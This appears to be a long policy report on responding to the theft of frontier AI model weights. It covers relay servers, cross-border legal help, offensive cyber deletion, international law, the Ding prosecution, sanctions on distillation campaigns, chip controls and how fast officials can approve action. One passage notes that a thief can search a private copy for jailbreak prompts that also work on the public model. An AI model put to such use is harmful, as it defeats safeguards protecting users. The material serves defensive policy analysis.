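| Australia: action direction | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure; company unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | Minister for Home Affairs | Order the company to take or stop a specific step | Inspector-General, parliamentary committee, limited court review |
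| Australia: intervention request | As above, for cyber incidents only, when a direction would not work | Minister for Home Affairs, with the Prime Minister and Defence Minister | Enter, copy, change, delete or disconnect, but not strike back at the attacker | As above, plus a report by ASD within three months |
| Japan: traffic data without agreement | Suspected link to a serious cyberattack, when other methods are not enough | Independent commission | Extract technical data from cross-border traffic | The same commission |
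| Japan: neutralisation | Urgent threat of serious harm from a cyberattack | Independent commission, or afterwards in an emergency; the Prime Minister also orders any military role | Disable or change the attacking server | The same commission |
| UK: equipment interference | Necessary for national security or another listed purpose | Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner | Obtain information from a computer | Investigatory Powers Commissioner and tribunal |
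| UK: direction under the Bill | Threat to a regulated company's systems that endangers national security | Secretary of State | Order the company to take specific steps | Ordinary courts |
| EU: AI Act | Breach of the Act or a serious risk from the model | European Commission | Demand information, access and safeguards; restrict the model | EU courts |
| EU members: NIS2 | Incident or security failing at a covered company | National authority | Issue binding instructions; other powers vary by country | National courts |

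## What can a state do once the weights have been copied?

Most of these powers concern the developer's own network, so they are much less useful once the whole file has left it. After that, a government has to go after the copy, and its chances of success depend heavily on where the copy is. In the California example, the weights have just reached a foreign server that the thief probably doesn't own.

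### The relay server

Thieves seldom send stolen data directly to their own computers, because the address could identify them. They rent a server from a hosting company under a false name, collect the file there and fetch it later. The server is usually a virtual machine, a share of a large computer that behaves like a separate one. The hosting company can pause it within seconds and save a snapshot of its disk and working memory. The thief then cannot fetch the file, and investigators have everything on the machine, perhaps including the key to an encrypted file and the address from which the thief logs in. If police seized the physical computer instead, they would lose the contents of its memory and cut off the other customers who share it.

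Police should check the server's traffic records before they erase anything. If little data has left the server since the weights arrived, they may have frozen the only stolen copy. If a terabyte has left, they have useful evidence, but the thief has the model. A careful thief would program the server to forward each piece of the file as it arrives, so that the server never holds more than a fragment. Even a thief who waits for the whole file needs only another 13 minutes to forward it at 10 gigabits per second.

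If the relay is in the United States, the FBI can ask the hosting company to suspend the customer, and a magistrate can sign a warrant to copy and delete the file. This is much harder when the relay is abroad, as in the example.

### Help from another country

Suppose the relay server is in the Netherlands. An American warrant has no force against a Dutch hosting company. If the server belongs to a company under American jurisdiction, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires that company to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. Otherwise the FBI needs Dutch officials to act under Dutch law.

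The formal route is a request for mutual legal assistance. Prosecutors send it to a central office in the Justice Department, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad, which passes it to a local prosecutor and often a judge. A presidential review group found in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average, whereas a relay server may hold the weights for only an hour.

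The Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 members, provides a quicker first step than a formal request. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night. A member can ask another to preserve data immediately, for at least 60 days, while the formal request follows. But preservation only protects the evidence, and the thief may still download the file. To prevent this, the local police must use their own powers to make the data inaccessible. In the Netherlands, a prosecutor with a judge's approval can order a hosting company to do this.

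The fastest approach is therefore for Dutch police to open their own case after a phone call from the FBI. They will need evidence they can show a judge, but the NSA may not want to explain how it knows about the server. The developer can instead supply its own logs, which show the file going to the server's address.

Police forces cooperate well when they have time to prepare. In February 2024, after a long investigation, forces from ten countries took down 34 servers belonging to LockBit, a ransomware gang. After a weight theft, police might have only an afternoon to act. The thief can also choose a hosting company that advertises that it ignores police requests, or one in a country outside the convention, such as Russia or China.

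The FBI could itself enter the foreign server, but doing so can be a crime in the other country. In 2000 it lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job interviews, recorded their passwords and used those passwords to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service, the FSB, opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

### Breaking into a hostile state's network

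Once the copy is on a foreign intelligence service's network, the local police will not help, and a state can reach it only by breaking into that network. American law treats finding the copy differently from destroying it.

Finding the stolen copy is ordinary espionage. The NSA may enter foreign computers to collect intelligence under Executive Order 12333, so it could search for the file and watch what the thief does with it. That authority does not allow it to delete anything.

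The US military can delete the stolen copy. Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the Pentagon, when properly authorised, to conduct cyber operations to defend the country, including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power against a "United States person". That term covers American companies, so the theft of a private developer's weights would qualify. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, would carry out the operation. Another provision, from 2018, lets the president and the defence secretary direct it to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. A single quiet theft might not amount to a campaign, though repeated attempts on several developers might.

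The other possibility is covert action, which US law defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government does not intend to acknowledge its role. The CIA normally carries it out, after the president has signed a finding that it is necessary. Congress decided in 2018 that secret military operations in cyberspace count as "traditional military activities", which the definition excludes. Cyber Command can therefore hide its role in wiping a server without going through the covert action process. The CIA might still be the better choice if the only copy is on an isolated machine that a human agent has to reach.

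### What international law allows

No treaty generally forbids states to spy on each other in peacetime, although states punish foreign spies under their own criminal laws. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of cyber operations, concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though a spy's methods may be. If Chinese intelligence copied the weights, the United States might therefore struggle to name a rule of international law that China had broken. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. But the agreement was not legally binding, and it would not cover an intelligence service that wanted the model for its own use.

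Deleting the copy goes beyond espionage, and states disagree about whether it would violate the other country's sovereignty. Britain has held since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle rather than a separate rule, so a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the bans on using force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. France said in 2019 that any cyberattack by a state on French systems violates its sovereignty. Germany and Japan also treat sovereignty as a binding rule, though Germany excludes negligible effects. The African Union went further in 2024, treating any unauthorised access by a foreign state as unlawful. The United States is somewhere in between. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that states' behaviour did not show a general ban on such operations, but a year later the US government told the United Nations that some operations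 below the level of force could be illegal.

A state that would otherwise be breaking the law can sometimes justify its operation as a countermeasure. This is a normally unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act, to make it stop or repair the harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body, set out the usual conditions in 2001:

- The other state must be responsible for the original wrong, and a state that accuses the wrong country is itself liable.
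- The response must be proportionate and must not involve force.
- Its effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- The injured state should first demand that the other side comply, except when it must act urgently to protect its rights.

Deletion fits these conditions fairly well. It cannot be undone, but the thief has no right to get the file back. A warning would defeat the purpose, and the United States and Britain both deny that one is always necessary. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because there may have been no original wrong.

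The disagreement over sovereignty makes little difference here, because a victim state can argue for wiping the copy on either view, provided it applies the same view to its own operations and to other states'. On the British view, the theft may have been lawful, but wiping the copy is lawful too. On the French view, wiping the copy infringes the thief's sovereignty, but the victim can call it a countermeasure because the theft infringed its own.

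The disagreement matters more if the copy is on a relay server in France, which has done nothing wrong. On the British view, wiping the file there could still be lawful. On the French view, it would violate France's sovereignty, and the victim could not justify it as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure may target only the state responsible for the theft. Cyber Command faced a similar problem in 2016, when it deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries. According to *The Washington Post*, officials argued over whether to tell those governments first and eventually notified about 15 of them. The law may also bar an ally from taking countermeasures for the victim. Estonia says that friendly states may join in, but France rejected this in 2019.

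### Could anyone delete every copy?

The thief needs only one surviving copy. If an operation has the same probability of finding and wiping each copy, independently of the others, its chance of wiping them all is that probability raised to the power of the number of copies.

| Chance of wiping each copy | One copy | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
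| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A state that had a nine in ten chance of destroying each stolen copy would be doing extremely well against a foreign intelligence service. But if there were ten copies, there would still be about a two in three chance that at least one survived. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten, the state would need about a 99 percent chance of success with each copy.

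The assumption that the copies are independent is doubtful. If all ten are on one network and one administrator's password opens every server, the state may be able to wipe them all with that password but can wipe none without it. In the extreme case, the chance of deleting all ten copies is the same as the chance of deleting one. But the first deletion may alert the thief, who then unplugs the other machines. The state can try to wipe all the copies at once, but only those it knows about. No network operation can reach a copy on a drive in a safe. If there is an even chance that one such drive exists, the 59 percent chance for five copies falls to about 30 percent.

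Even deleting every copy of the stolen model might not be enough, because the thief can use it to train another model by distillation. The account bans and hidden reasoning that protect the developer's public service would not get in the way. The new model would be a different file with a different hash, and would remain after the stolen one was deleted. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models.

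No one could verify that the operation had succeeded either. Officials could say only that they no longer saw a copy, and a thief who had hidden one on a single drive would look much the same to them as one who had lost everything. When police took over LockBit's servers, they found stolen data belonging to victims who had paid the gang to delete it. Officials told *The New York Times* in 2017 that Islamic State had often restored what Cyber Command deleted or moved it to other servers. The closest precedent for weights is the 2023 leak of Meta's language model. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files, but people had already shared them through a peer-to-peer network, and the files remained easy to find.

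Deletion can still gain time, which has some value because models quickly become outdated. It is most promising in the first hours, when there may be only one or two copies. Later, officials would have to weigh it against the intelligence they would lose, since wiping a server reveals that somebody has access to it. An agency that can monitor how a foreign service uses the stolen model may prefer to keep doing so rather than delete it.

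### Prosecuting the thief: Linwei Ding

When a government cannot reach the copy, it can still punish the people who took it or profit from it. The best American example so far is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who stole secrets about the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, but not the weights of any model.

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, an intern used his badge so that he seemed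 to be at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he told potential backers that they could "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is trade secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice, the maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026.

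In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government while he was taking the files. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and written that he would help China reach the international level in computing power, but he did so in late 2023, months after the uploads.

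The theft convictions alone still carried up to 70 years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria gave Ding a prison term one day short of a year, with two years of supervision after he gets out. The guidelines recommended no more than six months, but Chhabria said that range did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Business Today (2026) gives as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage verdicts reinstated, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

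More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. A stolen model would be many generations out of date by then, so prosecution cannot limit the damage from a particular theft. It might discourage the next insider, though a year in prison may not seem much to someone whom investors are offering a fortune. A weights case would be easier to prove in one respect, because Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he took were not trade secrets, and that argument would not be very convincing for a file that a developer keeps behind its strictest controls. To get the higher penalty, however, prosecutors would again have to show what the thief knew about the foreign government at the time of the theft.

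Ding was also living in California, where the FBI could arrest him. A hacker in Beijing is safe from arrest as long as he stays in China. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in 2014, and none has stood trial. Charges do restrict where the accused can travel, and occasionally a suspect goes to a country that will extradite him. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was trying to steal jet engine secrets, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and an American judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

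### Sanctions on those who benefit

A government can impose sanctions without a suspect in custody or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The US law that best fits a weight theft is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023. It requires the president to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of 12 listed sanctions on each company. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo by the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that the government made its first designations under the Act only on 24 February 2026, and that the Act also covers those who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support. If a foreign intelligence service passed stolen weights to a company,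 the government could sanction that company even if it took no part in the hack.

The State Department used the Act against Ding's network on 19 October. It sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. According to the Treasury notice, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (OFAC, 2026), Americans may no longer deal with the listed MiraclePlus funds except to import goods, and the funds' property in the United States is frozen. The funds also lose access to large American bank loans, to foreign exchange and bank transfers under American jurisdiction, and to significant American investment. These measures make up the minimum of five sanctions.

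It is too early to judge the effect of the sanctions. MiraclePlus, a venture firm founded by a former Microsoft executive, says it never invested in Zhisuan and is trying to get off the sanctions list, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The State Department says MiraclePlus provided seed money for an ownership stake. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified "necessary measures", as AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. Sanctions threaten an investor that wants American money and partners more than they threaten an intelligence service, which does not keep its money in American banks and probably gave up on American goodwill long ago.

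### The distillation campaigns as a test of sanctions

The American response to distillation in 2026 shows that a government may be slow to use these measures, even when it names the companies it blames. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of the debate since has been about what to do to such companies.

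The mildest serious proposal was to put the developers responsible on the Entity List. American and foreign suppliers then need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by American export rules, including advanced chips, and the Commerce Department normally refuses to grant one. To list a company, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes starting with this listing. If the distillation continued, the president would declare a new emergency under IEEPA, the main sanctions law, forbid American cloud companies from selling the listed developers computing power for training, and sanction the individuals and account resellers involved. The government would freeze the developers' property and cut off all dealings with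 them only as a last step. The article favours gradual escalation because sanctions are meant to change behaviour, and a government that starts with its strongest measure has nothing further to threaten.

The same article recommends against starting with the intellectual property Act, because it is unclear whether a model's answers to users are trade secrets. This uncertainty does not apply to weights.

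Congress considered the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the government assess distillation attacks, publish a list of the attackers, and authorise Entity List placement and sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The next day, the White House announced in a memorandum that it would explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

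The bill then seems to have stalled. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass it, and it will expire with this Congress in early January. Center for Data Innovation (2026) agreed that existing law was probably too weak against state-affiliated campaigns, but wanted a narrower bill that would not discourage legitimate research. The executive could already do much of what the bill authorises. The bill's public list would add pressure to act, and might make it embarrassing for officials to do nothing about a company they had named.

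The administration also made threats. On 22 July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's improvement. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. In September three agencies named six Chinese companies in their joint advisory. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), and there is no sign that it has done so since.

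There is little evidence that the threats worked. The single campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July was about nine times the size of the three it had disclosed in February. In November, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Reuters had found, from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

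Adding the companies to the Entity List might not have stopped them anyway. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, another Chinese developer, in January 2025, but Zhipu was still preparing a new flagship model in late 2026. Listed firms have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, trained models on rented computers in Southeast Asia, and bought American computing power through intermediaries. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before.

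A government might act more boldly after a weight theft, because it is clearly a crime and a greater loss. But the government would also have less evidence to show. Anthropic could point to thousands of accounts and millions of logged requests, whereas a skilled intruder leaves few traces, and officials may not want to reveal how they identified the intruder.

### Limits on computing power

A stolen model is of little use without chips to run it, but export controls on chips work better against training a model than against running one.

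The example model takes up one terabyte. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can just hold the weights, and two servers leave comfortable room to run the model. A foreign intelligence service can almost certainly obtain those 16 chips, far fewer than the many thousands needed to train a frontier model. The Trump administration has allowed H200 sales to Chinese commercial buyers case by case since January 2026, and American officials believe that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled chips that are more advanced than the H200.

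Chip controls limit how much the thief can do at once. One hacking team needs a few servers, but a company that wants to offer the stolen model to millions of people, or to keep thousands of AI agents looking for software flaws, needs far more. The thief also needs many chips to develop the model further. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis estimating that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent.

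The newest restriction, a Commerce Department rule, partly closes a well-known gap. Since 19 November 2026, it has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late, and one source said the rule could delay it further.

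These are forecasts, mostly from anonymous sources. If they are right, the rule will have slowed Chinese developers more than all the threats of sanctions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing remote computing would mainly hurt the large training runs behind flagship models. That loss would hardly affect someone running a stolen model on two servers. It could also make theft more attractive, because a country that cannot train the next model has more reason to steal it and would find the stolen one useful for longer.

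### Warning and patching

Some of the most useful measures work even if no one can find the copy or knows who has it. Officials and the developer can warn those the stolen model could harm. If the model is good at hacking, they should start with the makers of widely used software and the operators of hospitals, banks and power networks. If it could help with biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order should tighten their screening of customers. All of them need to know what the model could do in the developer's tests and roughly how long they have to prepare.

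The developer has a considerable advantage because it still has the original model. It can run the model on important software to look for the flaws the thief will find, and it probably has more chips for this than the thief does. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, could confirm the findings and pass them to the companies that must write the patches. The defenders would not find everything the thief finds, because a model gives different answers each time and the thief may ask better questions. They would also have to decide which software to check first, putting a program that runs a water plant ahead of a popular game.

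Writing a patch is often quicker than getting people to install it, as the Exchange attacks showed. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and a capable model would make this easier. For the most dangerous flaws, it may be worth fixing critical systems privately before releasing the patch to the public.

The developer's own customers are also at greater risk. Someone with the weights can try millions of prompts on a private copy until some get past the model's training to refuse. Those prompts may also work on the public version. The developer can add new screening programs or, if it has a good replacement ready, retire the model early.

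The thief may also learn from a warning that the developer knows about the theft. This does little harm once the thief has the file, unless police are about to freeze a relay server or an agency is watching the copy. In those cases, officials may ask the developer to delay the warning by a few hours or days. A longer delay would be hard to justify to a hospital that the thief attacked in the meantime.

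The warnings will go out faster if the people involved already know each other. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced on 22 October, would convene a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill would give the standards agency NIST 180 days to begin talking to AI companies and a year from the roundtable's creation to publish the standards. The bill is still in committee. The developer can draw up its own list of contacts much sooner, but that list is least likely to include the small hospitals and utilities that are slowest to install patches.

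## Who decides, and can they decide in time?

In the California example, no American official is in charge of both the people who know about the theft and the people who can cut the connection. A response needs decisions from people in several organisations, some of whom cannot act until someone else has.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the intelligence | The NSA, with whoever is responsible for the source | A version that protects the source |
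| Shutting down a server or connection | The developer | A reason to believe the warning |
| Cutting the link from outside | The cloud provider | The developer's request, a contract term or a court order |
| Searching a computer without consent | A magistrate judge | A sworn statement showing probable cause |
| Investigating the thief | The FBI | Evidence, from the developer or through a court |
| Helping the developer recover | CISA | The developer's invitation |
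| Disrupting a server abroad | The president or a delegate | Knowledge of the server and a way into it |

The shortest route needs only the first two decisions. The others matter if the developer refuses or can't be reached, or once a copy of the weights has left.

### How the agencies divide the work

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, sets out who does what when hackers attack a government or private network. For a "significant" incident, it puts three agencies in charge of different tasks:

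- The FBI investigates, collects evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to disrupt the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security helps the victim protect its systems, through a centre that is now part of CISA.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker.

The company still looks after its own business and customers. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy or certain other public interests. The theft of a leading model by a foreign intelligence service would almost certainly qualify, but an unexplained burst of traffic might not.

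The agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include the company's own staff. Senior National Security Council officials can order the creation of a group, and any two agencies that normally take part can request it. The government must also form one when a significant incident affects a company on a Homeland Security list of operators whose failure could be catastrophic. The list is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI developer is on it.

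The group has no commander. PPD-41 leaves every agency's legal powers as they were, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment. If the FBI wanted to watch the intruder for another hour while CISA wanted the developer to disconnect at once, neither could overrule the other. They would have to agree or take the dispute to the National Security Council's staff, unless the developer disconnected on its own first.

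Under PPD-41, whichever agency first learns of an incident must also notify the others "rapidly". This is the most important part of the directive in the first minutes of a weight theft, but the rule sets no deadline and specifies no contact.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

PPD-41 still appears to be in force. In December 2025, DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that the White House planned to re-examine the main policies on cyber operations and major attacks, including PPD-41. The strategy that followed in March 2026 left specific instructions to a later plan, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). No replacement for PPD-41 seems to have become public since.

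The text of PPD-41 has changed less than the agencies that have to carry it out. By March 2026 CISA had lost at least a third of its staff. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would absorb the centre it is meant to use for its PPD-41 role into other parts of the office.

Jay Clayton now holds two of the relevant posts. He is the Director of National Intelligence, and in November 2026 he also became acting National Cyber Director while Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, waits for Senate confirmation. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* describes the office, which Congress created in 2021, as the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity. The law also gives the National Cyber Director a part in coordinating the response to major attacks, but not the power to direct a criminal investigation,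 a military operation or an intelligence activity. Clayton can get the right people on a call, but neither post gives him the power to order a private developer to disconnect.

Combining the posts could save time if officials disagree about revealing a source, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and could settle the matter himself. But it also removes a useful disagreement, since a separate cyber director could argue for warning the company while the intelligence director argued for protecting the source. Clayton also has a third job, as chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

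Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommend improvements. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of the charter, says the recommendations concern existing legal powers. The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Nothing public gives it the power to direct the response to an incident, and its four named leaders do not include the heads of the FBI or CISA. It would be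 well placed, though, to recommend a single telephone number for reporting breaches.

New Kerala's *Trump Memo Expands NSA Role in Defending US Government Cyber Networks* (2026) reports that another memorandum of June 2026 lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives. These cover the government's national security systems, so the director could not use them to give orders to a commercial developer.

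### Who approves an operation abroad?

National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13, governs how the Pentagon gets approval for offensive cyber operations. Trump issued it in 2018, and its text is classified. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. This means the president can approve a type of operation in advance, within limits, and leave the decision on each case to the secretary.

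The argument for delegation is speed. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, wrote that the earlier approval process was "frozen solid" when he arrived. But an Obama-era order made an exception to that process, letting the defence secretary authorise certain "Emergency Cyber Actions" without first getting approval, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*.

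The State Department objected that NSPM-13 gave too little weight to diplomacy and to private companies abroad whose equipment an operation might pass through. This objection is serious in a weight theft because the relay server may belong to an innocent company in a friendly country. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported in November 2022 that a revised version would let the Pentagon keep most of its freedom, but it would have to send the White House details well in advance, and other agencies could formally dispute an operation. The Pentagon would struggle to give that much notice when a theft takes 13 minutes, or even 22 hours, unless the planning was already done.

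NSPM-13 also seems to remain in force, although the 2025 review covered it and any new version could be secret. Members of Congress waited more than 17 months to see the original, as MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy* reported. So nobody outside the government can say whether the defence secretary already has authority to erase stolen weights.

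In August 2026 Trump also allowed private firms to take part. Wiley Rein's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that vetted American security companies may spy on and disrupt criminal groups abroad under government supervision. Officials must approve every operation in writing, and each company must post a $1 million bond. The programme covers criminal organisations, so a firm could not use it against a foreign intelligence service. In the first hours of a theft, officials may not know whether the thief is a criminal group or an intelligence service.

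### The 13-minute copy

Once the NSA notices the theft, it has ten minutes left on the fastest line and 16 hours 40 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The next table compares these times with how long each approval might take. Figures marked "estimate" are assumptions for the exercise, and real times could differ a lot.

| Approval or step | Time it might take | Done in 10 minutes? | Done in 16 hours 40 minutes? |
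|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA clears an address for release | 2 hours (estimate) | No | Yes |
| Officials find and convince someone at the developer | 1 hour (estimate) | No | Yes |
| The developer checks its logs and cuts the connection | 10 minutes (estimate) | Only if it starts at once | Yes |
| The cloud provider agrees to block an address | 2 hours (estimate) | No | Yes |
| A judge approves a warrant | Under 15 minutes for some drink-driving warrants (documented); 6 hours here, including the drafting (estimate) | No | Probably |
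| The Commerce Department sends a written order | 4 hours 21 minutes after the first call about Fable 5 (documented) | No | Yes, if it had a legal basis |
| The agencies form a coordination group | 3 days after the SolarWinds attack became public in 2020 (documented) | No | Probably not |
| The military disrupts the foreign server | Days (estimate) | No | Only with access and authority already in place |

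Approval from the top of government is unlikely to be quicker. The 9/11 Commission (2004) documented one such decision, made in a situation nobody had planned for. Air traffic controllers alerted the military to the first hijacking at about 8:38 a.m. on 11 September 2001. The last hijacked plane crashed at 10:03. The vice president approved shooting down hijacked planes between 10:10 and 10:15, and the order reached the regional air defence headquarters at 10:31.

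Now suppose everyone has prepared. The NSA officer is allowed to release the address without asking for approval, has the phone number of the developer's on-duty engineer, and gets through in three minutes. The engineer takes two minutes to check the logs and one to block the address. This is about as fast as people can act, but the line carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so another 450 gigabytes leave during those six minutes and the thief ends up with 70 percent of the file.

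An automatic limit does far better. Suppose the developer's equipment keeps a running total of the data that the servers holding the weights send to destinations not on an approved list, and closes the connection when the total reaches 50 gigabytes. It would act after 40 seconds on the fast line and after about 67 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and in both cases the thief would get 5 percent of the file. The total has to cover all destinations together, or a thief could send 49 gigabytes to each of 21 servers. Prior authority is still useful on the fast line, because it can save the last third of the file if the automatic limit fails.

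### The 22-hour copy

On the slow line, the ordinary procedure can work. If the NSA takes two hours to clear the address, officials take an hour to find and convince the right person, and the developer takes ten minutes to act, the thief has 39 percent of the file when the connection closes. With everything prepared, closing the connection would take six minutes, and the thief would have just over 25 percent. Preparation keeps the thief from getting about a seventh of the file and leaves officials much more time to respond if something goes wrong.

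One likely problem is that the developer refuses. If agents then spend six hours getting a warrant, they still have more than seven hours to use it, provided the judge accepts that the warrant allows them to disconnect a server. The theft could also begin on a Friday night, when the first person to answer at the developer may have no authority to decide anything. Officials could contact the cloud provider at the same time as the developer.

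Communications may also fail. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reported that an internal system NSA employees use to share classified information went down on 17 November 2026. Clayton, the national intelligence director, saw no sign of an attack, but a thief could benefit from such an outage without causing it.

The time before copying starts may also be getting shorter. In November, the FBI warned that Artex, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer, can break into networks in under three hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*). Reaching well-guarded weights is much harder than getting into a network, but a plan that relies on weeks of warning while an intruder looks around may be out of date.

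### Giving authority in advance

The simplest form of prior authority is a signed agreement between the developer, the cloud provider and an agency such as the FBI. The agreement can set stricter conditions for larger steps. An engineer on duty might block a single foreign address as soon as an official asks, disconnect the servers that hold the weights if the logs support the warning, and call an executive before taking the public service offline. The developer's own staff would carry out each step. The provider would agree to act on the same request if the developer did not answer, and the developer would agree not to sue the provider for an honest mistake.

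A judge can do much less in advance. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the Supreme Court accepted warrants that take effect only when a stated event occurs, such as the delivery of a package. But there must be probable cause to believe that the event will happen, and agents normally have 14 days to use a warrant. The FBI could therefore prepare one when it knows that a particular group is about to steal a model, but it could not hold one indefinitely in case a theft occurs.

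The agreement needs triggers that an engineer on night duty can check, such as a transfer of more than 50 gigabytes from a weights server to an unapproved address, or a match with an address the NSA has supplied. "Suspicious activity" is too vague. The parties could require two triggers for a step that affects customers. They might also let one trigger justify a short pause while somebody looks for the second.

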